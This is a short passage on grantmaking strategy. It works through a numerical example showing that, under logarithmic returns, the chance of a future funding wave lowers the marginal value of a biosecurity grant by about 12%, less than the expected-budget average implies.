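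A donor can allow for such a wave before it comes, but averaging the possible budgets overstates its effect. Suppose biosecurity has a weight of 2%, so biology has $236 million, and there is a one in five chance of an extra $17.6 billion a year, which would raise that to $588 million. The expected budget is then $306 million. With logarithmic returns, however, the expected value of the next dollar is the same as if biology were certain to have $268 million. The chance of a wave therefore reduces the expected value of a grant to biology by about 12%, not the 23% that the expected budget implies.
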